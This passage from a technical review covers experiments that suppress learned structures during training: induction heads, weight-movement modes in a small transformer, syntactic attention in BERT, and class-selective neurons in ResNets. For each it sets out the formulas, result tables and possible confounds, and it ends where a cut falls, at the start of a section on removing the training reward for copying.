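Two other studies fit this conclusion. *Patterning* found that the number of induction heads depended on how strongly the training encouraged the induction pattern. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) kept copying useful but gave models a built-in route for it. At a sequence length of 128 tokens, the main network of these 1.7-billion-parameter models contained 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size. The models with the built-in route also copied random sequences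 better. The number of induction heads thus seems to depend on how much a model still gains from forming them.

The failed interventions do not show that suppressing a pattern can never work, because the penalty covered only one attention position and not the one next to it. A broader penalty might have blocked the shifted pattern as well, or the model might have learned a third way of copying.

### A lost capability or a delayed one

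In the experiments so far, networks kept the capability whenever training didn't fail altogether. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) reports an intervention after which a small network mostly failed to learn an induction task, even though the data still rewarded learning it. The intervention prevented the weights from moving in certain directions, rather than targeting an attention head or a pattern.

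The network was a one-layer transformer with 13,472 parameters. Each sequence had a task marker followed by five tokens from a vocabulary of six. One token, the anchor, appeared once with its target directly after it and again at the end, where the network had to predict the target. Two other tokens filled the remaining places. Honarvar used 864 of the 1,080 possible sequences for training and the other 216 for testing.

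He first trained the network normally for 10,000 steps and recorded its weights every 10 steps. From these records he extracted directions of movement, called modes, along which many weights change together in fixed proportions. He ranked the modes by their effect on the network's outputs. Then he restarted from the same initial weights and removed the leading modes from every gradient:

$$\tilde{g} = g - U_K U_K^{\top} g$$

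Here $g$ is the original gradient and the columns of $U_K$ are the $K$ suppressed directions. If there were only two weights, with a gradient of (3, 4) and a suppressed direction of (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4), so the first weight would not change and the second would learn as before.

Honarvar compared this with two kinds of control. In one, he suppressed other modes that moved the weights by a similar amount but affected the outputs less. In the other, he shuffled the leading modes within each weight matrix or vector. This preserved their size but changed which weights moved together. The table shows average accuracy on the test sequences over five runs.

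| Suppressed directions | Step 7,000 | Step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 99.4% |
| The leading mode | 29.8% | 34.6% |
| Three leading modes | 21.5% | 35.6% |
| Five leading modes | 38.6% | 48.3% |
| One, three or five modes with similar movement but less effect | 86.1–89.1% | 93.2–98.0% |
| One, three or five leading modes, shuffled | 95.7–96.0% | 99.5% |

Apart from the anchor, each sequence contains three different tokens, so a network that picked one of them at random would be right a third of the time. At step 7,000, the networks without their leading modes were close to this level. None of them reached 90% accuracy by step 10,000, whereas every unsuppressed run did. Given the controls, removing an arbitrary direction is unlikely to cause this damage. However, removing five modes reduced accuracy less than removing one or three.

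The result provides little evidence about induction heads. The network has only one layer, so it can't form the standard two-layer circuit and must solve the task differently, perhaps by using the small number of positions in which the anchor can occur. Honarvar does not connect the modes to particular heads or circuits. He also had to complete a normal training run to find out which directions to suppress.

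He points out that training stopped too early to show whether the suppressed networks would eventually recover. The capability may only have been delayed, so that more training under the same suppression would produce it, or it may have been lost however long training continued. Average accuracy was still rising between steps 7,000 and 10,000, by 5 to 14 percentage points, which suggests a delay. But results varied widely between runs, and a rising average doesn't guarantee that any of them would reach 99%. Suppressing five directions also left the network free to move in 13,467 others, so another solution may well have existed, though training might not have found it.

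#### Why a flat learning curve is ambiguous

A network can appear to make no progress for a long time and then learn a task quickly. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which three components have to develop together. In its simplest form, three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ must reach a product of 1, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent pushes $a$ upward with a force of

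$$(1-abc)\,bc$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this force is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ were already at 1, it would be 0.9, about ninety times as strong. Each component learns slowly until the others are partly in place, and then all three improve together.

In the Omniglot network, the three components are using the first layer's previous-token information, matching queries to keys, and copying the label. When Singh and colleagues gave the network finished query-key matching from the start of training, it learned to copy without the long plateau.

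The toy model also shows how suppression could produce either outcome. Halving $b$ at the start roughly halves the initial force on $a$ and $c$, which lengthens the plateau but still lets the route form. Holding $b$ at zero throughout removes the force on $a$ and $c$, so this route can never form, and the capability can appear only if the network has another one. During the plateau, the network's outward behavior may look much the same in both cases.

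In the single-head experiments, the heads improved suddenly at different times, all later than the full network. If Singh and colleagues had stopped training as soon as the full network had learned the task, they might have concluded that some heads could not learn it.

No finite training run can prove that a capability would never appear, but a longer run can make it less plausible that the capability is only delayed. Honarvar's unsuppressed networks had all passed 90% by step 7,000, and the suppressed networks were trained for less than one and a half times that long. Elsewhere in the paper, he trained similar networks for 100,000 steps. Training the suppressed networks for that long would be a much stronger test of whether they had lost the capability.

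## Penalizing attention to syntax in BERT

Honarvar stopped training after 10,000 steps, too early to tell whether a capability was delayed or lost. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes an older experiment on a larger network, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers penalized attention between grammatically related words and followed the results for 300,000 steps. The model's predictions kept improving, but its score on a grammar test did not.

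BERT's training hides 15% of the tokens in a text, and the network has to predict them from the words on both sides. Its heads can therefore attend forwards as well as backwards, unlike those of GPT-2 or Pythia.

### Measuring the structure and the capability

In the sentence "The bird builds ugly nests", the adjective "ugly" modifies "nests", and "nests" is the object of "builds". A dependency parse records such links by giving every word except the main verb one parent. In trained BERT models, some attention heads specialize in one kind of link. One head may connect adjectives with their nouns, for example, and another may connect verbs with their objects. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure, and they measure it in three steps:

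1. For each word, they take the other word with which a head exchanges the most attention, in either direction. This counts as the head's guess at the word's parent.
2. For each kind of link, they choose the head whose guesses are most often right.
3. They calculate the share of all links that the chosen heads identify correctly.

The result is the unlabeled attachment score, or attachment score for short:

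$$\text{attachment score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{R}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in R} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{h}_R(x) = y\right]$$

Here $R$ is a kind of link, $(x, y)$ is a word and its parent, $\hat{h}_R(x)$ is the parent guessed by the best head for that kind of link, and $N$ is the total number of links. Suppose a text contains 60 adjective links, of which the best head finds 48, and 40 object links, of which another head finds 20. The score is then $(48 + 20)/100 = 0.68$. Because the search covers every head in every layer, the score would also detect attention to syntax that had moved to a different head.

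Chen and colleagues measured grammatical ability with BLiMP (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a test made up of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ by a word or so, and only one is acceptable, as in "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people agreed with the official answers 88.6% of the time. To score a sentence with BERT, Chen and colleagues hid each token in turn and added up the log probabilities that the model gave to the hidden tokens.

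A program generated the sentences from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that many of them have implausible meanings and that their structures vary too little. Warstadt and colleagues had anticipated the first objection, arguing that both sentences in such a pair are equally implausible, so a difference in probability still reflects the grammar. The lack of variety is harder to dismiss, since a model could do well on these constructions and poorly on others.

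### Structure first, then grammar

Chen and colleagues trained three ordinary models from different random starting points. In each, the attachment score jumped within a short stretch of training and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise steeply soon afterwards. Both changes accompanied a sharp drop in the prediction loss, roughly between steps 20,000 and 30,000.

To date such a change, they looked for the moment at which a measure $f$ accelerates most:

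$$\text{onset} = \arg\max_t\ \big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

If the attachment score rises by 0.01 in the 5,000 steps before $t$ and by 0.20 in the 5,000 steps after it, the expression equals 0.19 at $t$. The onset is the step where the expression is largest.

Accuracy can make steady progress look sudden, because an answer counts as correct only once it crosses a threshold. The researchers therefore repeated the measurements without thresholds, using the amount of attention between related words and the relative probability of the two BLiMP sentences, and both measures still rose abruptly.

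The order of events suggests that the grammatical ability depends on the attention structure. Timing alone can't establish this, for the same reason it couldn't for induction heads, so Chen and colleagues trained more models in which they interfered with the structure.

### A penalty on the strongest head

They added a term to the loss for every pair of grammatically linked words:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{prediction}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i}\ \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

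$$\gamma(x_i, x_j) = \max_{\text{heads}} \alpha_{ij} + \max_{\text{heads}} \alpha_{ji}$$

$D(x_i)$ is the set of words whose parent is $x_i$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is a head's attention from word $i$ to word $j$. The maxima are over all heads in all layers. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it.

Suppose the strongest attention from "builds" to "nests" is 0.8 and the strongest in the other direction is 0.3. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the value used for suppression, this pair adds 0.0011 to the loss. A passage with 400 similar pairs would add 0.44, which is substantial next to a prediction loss of about 2.

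Because the penalty uses the maximum across heads, the model can't avoid it by moving the link between two words to another head, which would then set the penalty. But like the copying penalty of Şahin and colleagues, this one applies only to direct attention between particular positions. Information about "nests" could still reach "builds" through a third word, much as the penalized copying models read the token they needed from one position further on.

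### How much grammar survives

The suppressed models showed neither the jump in structure nor a clear onset of grammatical ability. The table gives averages over three runs. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. The researchers trained the finished models a little further on each task before testing them on it.

| Model | Loss, 100,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP | Loss, 300,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP |
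|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Structure suppressed | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Structure promoted | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Guessing scores 0.50 on BLiMP. At 100,000 steps, the ordinary model scored 0.24 above chance and the suppressed model 0.17 above it, about 71% of the ordinary model's margin. At 300,000 steps, the margins were 0.25 and 0.12, so the suppressed model's share had fallen to about 48%. The standard errors of the suppressed model's scores are 0.03 and 0.05, so the apparent decline may be chance, but there is no sign of a recovery.

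The penalty is unlikely to have only slowed down training. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed model predicted hidden words about as well as the ordinary model had after 100,000, with losses of 1.76 and 1.77 respectively. If it had been learning the same things more slowly, it should also have had a similar score on BLiMP, a test of grammar, but it scored 0.62 where the ordinary model had scored 0.74. The suppressed model had learned other ways to lower its loss, which improved its grammar less.

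They did more for GLUE, where the gap shrank from 0.05 to 0.01. However, the extra training before each GLUE test changes the model's weights, so the model could learn something it lacked, whereas the BLiMP test leaves the weights unchanged.

After 300,000 steps, the suppressed BERT's average score of 0.62 was about the same as that of a model with no representation of sentence structure. Warstadt and colleagues tested a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it using counts from a large collection of text, and it scored 61.2%. The comparison is rough because the two models learned from different texts and scored the sentences differently.

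The suppressed BERT and the 5-gram model had similar average scores, but they may have failed on different constructions. The 5-gram model scored 79.5% on irregular verb forms, such as "Aaron broke the unicycle" versus "Aaron broken the unicycle", but only 36.9% on sentences that leave out a noun, which is worse than guessing. The suppressed BERT stayed above chance, so it would be too strong to say that it lost its grammatical ability.

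Promoting attention to syntax instead of penalizing it produced almost no gain on BLiMP and made the model worse at everything else in the table. If the structure does support grammar, a moderate amount of it seems to be enough. Chen and colleagues suggest that the structure only has to pass some threshold, because BLiMP accuracy in the promoted runs began to rise sharply while the attachment score was still increasing.

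### The alternative strategy

The suppressed model's loss also dropped suddenly, at about 6,000 steps, long before the ordinary model began to form its syntactic structure. For a while, the suppressed model predicted hidden words better than the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues conclude that it had learned another way to predict them, which they call the alternative strategy.

The researchers took short passages of various lengths from 1,000 documents, hid one token in each, and measured the probability the model gave to that token. When the suppressed model's loss dropped, its predictions started to improve for the longer passages first, then for progressively shorter ones. In the ordinary model, predictions for all lengths improved at about the same time, when the syntactic structure appeared, though the researchers may have saved too few checkpoints at that stage to see an order.

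An ordinary BERT attends mostly to the nearest words, but in the suppressed model distance was a much poorer predictor of where a head would attend. The suppressed model seems to have concentrated on a few words that could be anywhere in the passage. Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about this, reporting higher entropy (more widely spread attention) in the text and lower entropy in a figure caption. Only the lower entropy fits their interpretation.

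They think the alternative strategy uses the broader content of a passage in place of local grammar, which would make it a different algorithm in the terms used earlier. It would be only a partial substitute. In a passage about eggs, trees and feathers, for example, the topic would help a model guess the missing word in "The birds build ___". It would be little help in choosing between "build" and "builds", because that choice depends on one particular word, "birds". A model with this strategy could therefore predict many words correctly and still fail on sentence pairs that differ only in grammar.

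Training still rewarded the network for learning the verb forms, because it hides verbs along with other words, and predicting "build" correctly lowers the loss. The copying penalty also left the reward for the affected capability in place, but here the network developed no full substitute in 300,000 steps.

BLiMP may also exaggerate the damage, because it tests sentences in isolation. The surrounding text rarely determines which of two verb forms is correct, but a model that has learned to rely on that text might handle any isolated sentence less well.

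#### Do the two strategies compete?

The alternative strategy appeared early when the syntactic structure was suppressed. From this, Chen and colleagues argue that the two compete in ordinary training, and that learning the structure holds back the alternative strategy. They connect this with simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first.

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, describe one way in which such competition could work. Let $A$ be the weight that a head gives to a useful token and $s$ the score from which the head computes this weight. The gradient that would raise or lower the score is

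$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = A\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} - \sum_k A_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_k}\right)$$

where the sum runs over all tokens. The factor $A$ in front means that a token with almost no attention also gets almost no gradient. If the bracket stays the same, a weight of 0.002 produces a gradient a hundred times smaller than a weight of 0.2. A head that has settled on one set of tokens is therefore slow to discover that others would be more useful. In a small transformer trained on artificial program code, Zhao and Du saw attention go first to separators such as "=" and ";", and only later to the variables needed for the answer.

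This parallels the BERT experiment but doesn't explain it, since separators are a much cruder kind of syntax than links between words. The small gradients also can't fully explain sudden learning. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) found sudden improvements in transformers with linear attention, a variant chosen to avoid such small gradients. In those models, pushing attention towards or away from the best pattern during training changed how long the loss stayed flat.

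### Lifting the penalty partway through

If the alternative strategy is useful, a model might benefit from learning it first and the syntactic structure afterwards. Chen and colleagues tested this by training models with the penalty and setting $\lambda$ to zero at different points, and found that the outcome depended heavily on the timing.

When the researchers lifted the penalty after 3,000 steps, before the alternative strategy was established, the syntactic structure appeared earlier and with a larger jump than in ordinary training. At 100,000 steps, this model had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary one (1.75 against 1.77). Luck may account for part of the advantage, because the researchers chose 3,000 steps for giving the lowest test loss at 100,000 steps. By 300,000 steps, the losses were equal.

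The later the penalty was lifted, the smaller the jump was and the longer it took to appear, until there was no clear jump. The models with no clear jump had missed the structure even though nothing now prevented it from forming, but their overall quality suffered only moderately. Models whose penalty ended around step 6,000, while the alternative strategy was emerging, did worst on every measure. On BLiMP, they came last in every category of grammar except one.

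A model released from the penalty late also has less time to learn without it. Chen and colleagues accounted for this by comparing the models again 50,000 steps after each release, and they found the same pattern.

The structure may have failed to form after a late release because small changes to the weights no longer led towards it, even though a network with the structure would have done better. The experiments don't test this directly, but it is more likely than the explanation Singh and colleagues suggested for racing heads, that an established alternative strategy might leave the structure too little error to learn from. The continuously suppressed model still had a loss of 2.02 at 100,000 steps, well above the ordinary 1.77, so there was plenty of error left to remove.

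They also don't show that a model released later can never form the structure. The paper's comparison at 300,000 steps includes only the model released at step 3,000, which had formed the structure anyway. A model released at, say, 20,000 steps might still form it much later.

Even the model released at 3,000 steps gave probabilities for hidden words that differed from those of ordinary models by more than two ordinary models differ from each other on average. The 3,000 steps of suppression had a lasting effect on its outputs that the average scores do not show.

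### Is the structure necessary?

Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that syntactic attention structure is necessary for grammatical capabilities to develop, but some of their evidence makes this less certain.

They examined 25 publicly available BERT models that differ only in their random seeds, and found no correlation between a model's attachment score and its BLiMP accuracy. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, take this to mean that the strength of the structure doesn't explain how good a model's grammar eventually becomes. But the result is also compatible with a threshold beyond which more of the structure doesn't help. All 25 models had trained normally and presumably had plenty of the structure, so they may all have been past that threshold, and a model without the structure could still do worse.

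The penalty's side effects are a more serious problem. Grammatically related words are often close together, so penalizing attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues themselves describe the suppressed model as treating a text somewhat like an unordered collection of words. Its poor grammar might therefore result from losing local context rather than from losing heads that specialize in grammatical links.

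A control could separate these explanations by penalizing attention between unrelated words at the same distances, with the same total penalty, and testing whether BLiMP accuracy falls as far. Honarvar used controls of this kind when he suppressed directions of weight movement, but the BERT experiment has none.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may have affected some other factor tied to the structure. But they point out that when they lifted the penalty at different times, the onset of the structure shifted, and the onset of grammatical ability shifted with it, always coming second. This strengthens the case that the two are connected, but it doesn't establish whether the attention pattern itself matters or something that develops alongside it.

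The network may also have represented grammar in a form the attachment score can't detect, such as links that pass through an intermediate word. Chen and colleagues allow for something like this near the end of the paper, where they state that certain capabilities depend on the structure and add that "the model eventually discovers alternative ways to represent some of them". They don't say which capabilities, but the remark fits a model that keeps between half and three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

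A network can evidently learn a good deal of English grammar without syntactic attention structure. An LSTM, an older design that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward, can't have this structure because it has no attention heads, yet one scored 69.8% on BLiMP in tests by Warstadt and colleagues. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that a BERT model, trained in the usual way under this penalty, did not find an equally good replacement.

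### The same penalty in left-to-right models

Aoyama and Wilcox applied a very similar penalty to small GPT-2 models with two layers of eight heads, which predict each word only from those before it. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the attachment score rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it hardly rose at all. BLiMP accuracy was highest in the ordinary model and lowest in the strongly penalized one. The link between suppressing the pattern and weaker grammar is therefore not limited to BERT, but the replication has the same weakness, because it also penalizes attention to nearby words.

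Aoyama and Wilcox mainly wanted to know how closely language models resemble human readers. People tend to read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict, so a language model's probabilities can help predict reading times. They measured how much these probabilities improve a statistical model that already uses each word's length and frequency. During ordinary training, this improvement grows up to a point and then often shrinks, even as the language model keeps getting better at predicting text. The turning point came at about the same time as the specialized attention heads appeared.

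They first ablated heads to find the responsible ones. In Pythia-70M, heads with a stronger induction pattern did more harm to the fit with one set of reading times. But across five models, several checkpoints and four sets of reading data, some correlations were positive and others negative, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

Preventing specialized heads from forming during training had a clearer effect than removing them from a finished model, so the two methods led to different conclusions about the same structures. At the end of training, models with the syntactic penalty mostly fitted human reading times better than ordinary models did, while a penalty on the induction pattern gave mixed results. Aoyama and Wilcox infer that the formation of specialized heads changes what the model learns afterwards, and that this later learning worsens the fit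 to reading times.

The penalty could improve the fit to human reading simply by hindering training, since ordinary models fit best when they are only partly trained. Comparing penalized and ordinary models with the same prediction loss would help to rule this out.

### Slowing attention down

More recently, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Less Is More*, found a lasting benefit from briefly slowing how attention learns, without targeting any particular pattern. They trained a GPT-style model with 270 million parameters and 20 layers. Early in training, they cut the learning rate of the query and key matrices, which control where a head attends, to a quarter of its normal value in the upper half of the layers. The rest of the model learned at the normal rate. They lifted the restriction once the lower layers had begun to attend to earlier occurrences of the same token, usually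 after 3 to 6% of training.

The average perplexity over three runs fell from 26.80 to 26.30. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a value of 26 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 26 equally likely tokens. The slowed models also needed 13% less text to match the ordinary models' final loss. Halving the learning rate of the whole network raised perplexity to 31.42, so the benefit did not come from slower learning in general.

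Zhu and colleagues think that the upper layers normally come to depend too early on features that the lower layers are still changing. To measure how much a model relied on attention in its upper half, they set the queries and keys there to zero, which makes each head attend evenly to all available positions. At the end of training, this raised the perplexity of an ordinary model by 146 but that of a slowed model by only 17. The two models had reached similar performance but distributed their computation very differently, though the intervention lasted for only a small part of training.

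In BERT, the advantage of brief suppression had disappeared by 300,000 steps. Zhu and colleagues trained on a fixed 2.5 billion tokens, and the advantage they found might also disappear in a longer run. The benefit also depends on the architecture. Many recent language models use gated MLPs, which multiply two transformed versions of their input together. In one such model, based on Meta's LLaMA, slowing the upper layers improved perplexity by only 0.02.

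## Penalizing class-selective neurons in image classifiers

The penalties on copying and syntax acted on attention patterns, but earlier work on image classifiers applied the same method to individual neurons. Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, penalized neurons that respond mainly to one class of image, such as cats, and tried many penalty strengths. Up to a certain strength, their networks classified images as well as networks trained without the penalty, or better.

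These networks are convolutional, meaning each layer slides a set of small filters across the image. Leavitt and Morcos treated each filter as one neuron and averaged its response over the whole image.

### The selectivity index

A neuron is class-selective if its average activation is much higher for one class than for the others. Leavitt and Morcos measured this with an index:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

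Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for its preferred class, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. (The full formula adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) For example, if a neuron's average activation is 0.9 for cats, 0.4 for dogs and 0.2 for lorries, then $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is 0.3 and the index is (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. A neuron scores 0 if it responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

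A neuron with a low index can still carry information. If a neuron's activation is 1.0 for each of 100 animal classes and 0.6 for each of 100 other classes, it separates animals from everything else, but its index is only about 0.11.

Interest in selective neurons came partly from neuroscience, where Hubel and Wiesel won a Nobel prize for finding neurons in the visual cortex that detect edges (*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024). Selective neurons are also easy to interpret. Meta AI's plain-language account of the experiments (2020) gives the example of treating neurons that respond to cats as the "cat" part of the network.

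Ablation studies had not settled whether class-selective neurons matter. Leavitt and Morcos cite studies in which a neuron's selectivity did not predict how much a network needed it, and one in which removing many selective neurons together did more harm. In another, removing them lowered accuracy on some classes but raised it on others, so overall accuracy hardly changed. None of these experiments could show whether a network has to learn selective neurons at all.

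### Accuracy at different penalty strengths

Leavitt and Morcos therefore added the index to the training loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_{l,u}$$

$L$ is the number of penalized layers and $U_l$ is the number of neurons in layer $l$. Averaging within each layer first keeps the later layers, which have more neurons, from dominating the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos write the term with the opposite sign, so their $\alpha$ equals $-\lambda$. They do not penalize the output layer, which has to be class-selective for the network to classify images.

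Their main experiments used ResNet18, a network with 18 layers, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. They also trained ResNet20 on CIFAR10, a set with ten classes. They ran each setting 20 times.

| Network | Penalty $\lambda$ | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| ResNet18 | 1 | 0.22 | 53.6%, the highest |
| ResNet18 | 3 | 0.12 | No detectable difference from $\lambda = 0$ |
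| ResNet18 | Above 3.5 | Below 0.10 | Increasingly worse |
| ResNet20 | 0 | 0.22 | Ordinary accuracy |
| ResNet20 | 1 | 0.07 | First detectable drop |
| ResNet20 | 30 | 0.003 | Clearly worse |

In ResNet20, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by two percentage points. In VGG16, an older design without the additive connections of a ResNet, a tenfold reduction lowered accuracy by about one point.

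Varying the penalty's strength, a dose-response design, showed that ResNet18 normally learns about three times as much selectivity as it needs for its usual accuracy. Testing only $\lambda = 1$ would have suggested that selectivity is harmful in this network, and testing only a very strong penalty would have suggested that it is essential. Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention in BERT at only one strength, so we don't know whether a smaller reduction would have preserved its grammatical ability.

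Varying the penalty's strength also helps separate the effect of losing a structure from side effects of the penalty. In ResNet20, accuracy fell only slightly until $\lambda$ reached about 30, when almost no selectivity was left to remove. Beyond that point, a stronger penalty could reduce accuracy simply by outweighing the classification loss, so the results at moderate strengths are better evidence about selectivity itself.

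Leavitt and Morcos also reversed the penalty to reward selectivity. Even the smallest reward lowered accuracy, and a reward of strength 5 reduced ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%. Ordinary training seems to produce about as much selectivity as a network can have without losing accuracy.

The reason ResNet18 improved under a mild penalty is less clear. When Leavitt and Morcos penalized a related measure that also accounts for how much a neuron's responses vary, accuracy did not improve. But as with class selectivity, reducing this measure did much less harm than increasing it.

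### Did selectivity move into combinations of neurons?

Neurons that are not very selective individually can be highly selective in combination. Suppose neuron A activates at 1.0 for cats and 0.8 for dogs, while neuron B activates at 0.8 for cats and 1.0 for dogs. Each has a selectivity index of only 0.11. But the next layer computes weighted sums of neurons, and the sum A − 0.8B is 0.36 for cats and 0 for dogs, which is perfectly selective. If this were the penalty's only effect, it would have moved selectivity from individual neurons to combinations of them without removing it from the network.

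Leavitt and Morcos ran two tests of whether the penalty had only spread selectivity across neurons. The first used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two networks' activations while ignoring differences that a reversible linear recombination of neurons could explain. If the penalty had only spread selectivity, a penalized network should resemble an ordinary one as closely as it resembles another penalized one. They compared 190 pairs of penalized networks with 400 pairs that each had one penalized and one ordinary network. The mixed pairs were significantly less similar at every penalty strength except the weakest one in ResNet18, and the gap grew as the penalty increased.

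The penalized networks had therefore learned something different, but their new activations could still contain selective combinations. In the second test, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer directly for the set of combinations with the highest average selectivity:

1. They represented each combination as a direction in the space of the layer's activations, with as many directions as the layer had neurons.
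2. They required all directions to be at right angles to each other. Otherwise the search could have chosen the most selective direction again and again.
3. They chose the directions using one set of images and measured their selectivity on another.

Averaged over the network, the highest selectivity found among combinations of neurons fell as the penalty grew, but in the last two convolutional layers it was about the same at every penalty strength. The combinations were always more selective than the individual neurons, as expected from a search for the most selective ones.

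That exception makes sense because the output layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the neurons before it, so an accurate network must have combinations of neurons near the output that favour particular classes. Selectivity there seems to have moved from single neurons into combinations, while in earlier layers the penalty reduced it more generally. But the test averages over all directions, so a few highly selective combinations could have survived in the earlier layers too.

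Penalizing only some layers gave similar results. Penalizing the first three improved ResNet18's accuracy and barely affected ResNet20's. Penalizing the last three raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point at best and lowered ResNet20's.

#### Compensation or an unnecessary structure?

The networks may have compensated for the missing selectivity, or they may never have needed much of it. Meta AI illustrates the second possibility by comparing selectivity to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel it. Accuracy on ordinary test images isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

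According to Meta AI, later tests by the same researchers found that the less selective networks cope better with blur and noise but are more vulnerable to images deliberately altered to fool them. This suggests that the penalty led the networks to learn a different algorithm rather than a new way of implementing the same one.

### Penalizing selectivity early or late

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied the start of training to find out why networks learn so much class selectivity if they don't need that much. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network whose layers form four successive modules, on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

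Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It fell within a few epochs in the first three modules but stayed high in the last. Ablating the most selective neurons in the first and third modules did more harm early in training than later. But in the first three modules, ablating randomly chosen neurons did even more harm at every stage, so the selective neurons there were not especially important, even early in training.

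Ranadive and colleagues then penalized selectivity in the first three modules, using the penalty of Leavitt and Morcos with $\lambda = 20$. They report accuracy as curves, averaged over five runs, without numerical values:

| Period with the penalty | Result |
|---|---|
| From the start onward | Clearly lower accuracy, with no full recovery in 60 epochs |
| From epoch 5 onward | Almost the same accuracy as without a penalty |
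| From epoch 1, 2, 3 or 4 onward | Similar to starting at epoch 5 |
| First four epochs only | Lower accuracy at first, with recovery by about epoch 20 |

Only the first epoch seems to matter, and even then the damage is reversible. In BERT, by contrast, some models did not form the syntactic structure when the penalty was lifted late.

The researchers speculate that selective neurons give an untrained network a crude shortcut. At the start of training, its early and late layers represent images in similar ways, so a selective signal from an early layer could pass almost unchanged to the output. Robinson (2025) found that another kind of specialized neuron, one that resembles neurons in the brain, can emerge in layers without nonlinear activation functions. This is consistent with specialization arising while a network is still close to linear, but it doesn't show that early selectivity helps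 training.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies largely agree at similar penalty strengths. Ranadive and colleagues found that a penalty of 1 had little effect, even when it was applied from the start of training, and that a penalty of 5 lowered accuracy. In Leavitt and Morcos's ResNet18 experiments, a penalty of 1 was harmless but penalties above 3.5 were harmful. Ranadive and colleagues also found that a network can tolerate a much stronger penalty if it first trains for an epoch without one.

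Leavitt and Morcos had tried something similar by raising the penalty gradually over the first five epochs, and their results hardly changed. But they still applied some penalty during the first epoch, when Ranadive and colleagues found the harm occurred. The studies also used different datasets, and Leavitt and Morcos usually penalized all hidden layers, so the same $\lambda$ may not have the same effect in both studies.

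The early harm may also have little to do with selectivity. A network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of log 1,000, or about 6.9. With a mean selectivity of 0.3, roughly the level at which the first three modules settle, a penalty weight of 20 adds 6 to the loss. At the start of training, the network could therefore greatly lower its total loss by making its neurons respond more evenly, without learning to classify anything. After an epoch of ordinary training, it already has useful features to adjust.

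Having few images per class in each training batch could make this worse. Leavitt and Morcos computed the penalty separately on each batch, which contained 20 or more images per class on average in their ResNet18 and ResNet20 experiments. Ranadive and colleagues used batches of 256 images from 1,000 classes. If they computed the penalty in the same way, most classes would be missing from each batch, and most of the others would have only one image. The penalty would then discourage neurons from responding strongly to any particular image, whatever its class.

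One way to test this would be to shuffle the class labels used in the penalty while keeping the correct labels for the classification loss. If the shuffled penalty did as much damage in the first epoch as the original, the cause would be a general restriction on the neurons' responses rather than the loss of class selectivity.

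## Removing the training signal that rewards copying

The penalties on copying, syntax and class selectivity all left the reward for the capability in place. After their own penalty and resets failed, Şahin and colleagues removed the reward for copying by changing which of a model's predictions counted towards the loss. They wanted to train a language model with little reward for copying and see which other abilities it still developed.

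They were mainly interested in the proposal in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads are responsible for much of in-context learning. This is plausible for extractive tasks, where the answer is in the prompt. If the examples show that the model should pick the first word of each list, it only has to find that word and repeat it. In an abstractive task, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of two other countries, the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Induction heads could underlie these tasks too only if they do more than copy tokens, or if the mechanisms that solve the tasks develop out of them.

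### Which predictions count

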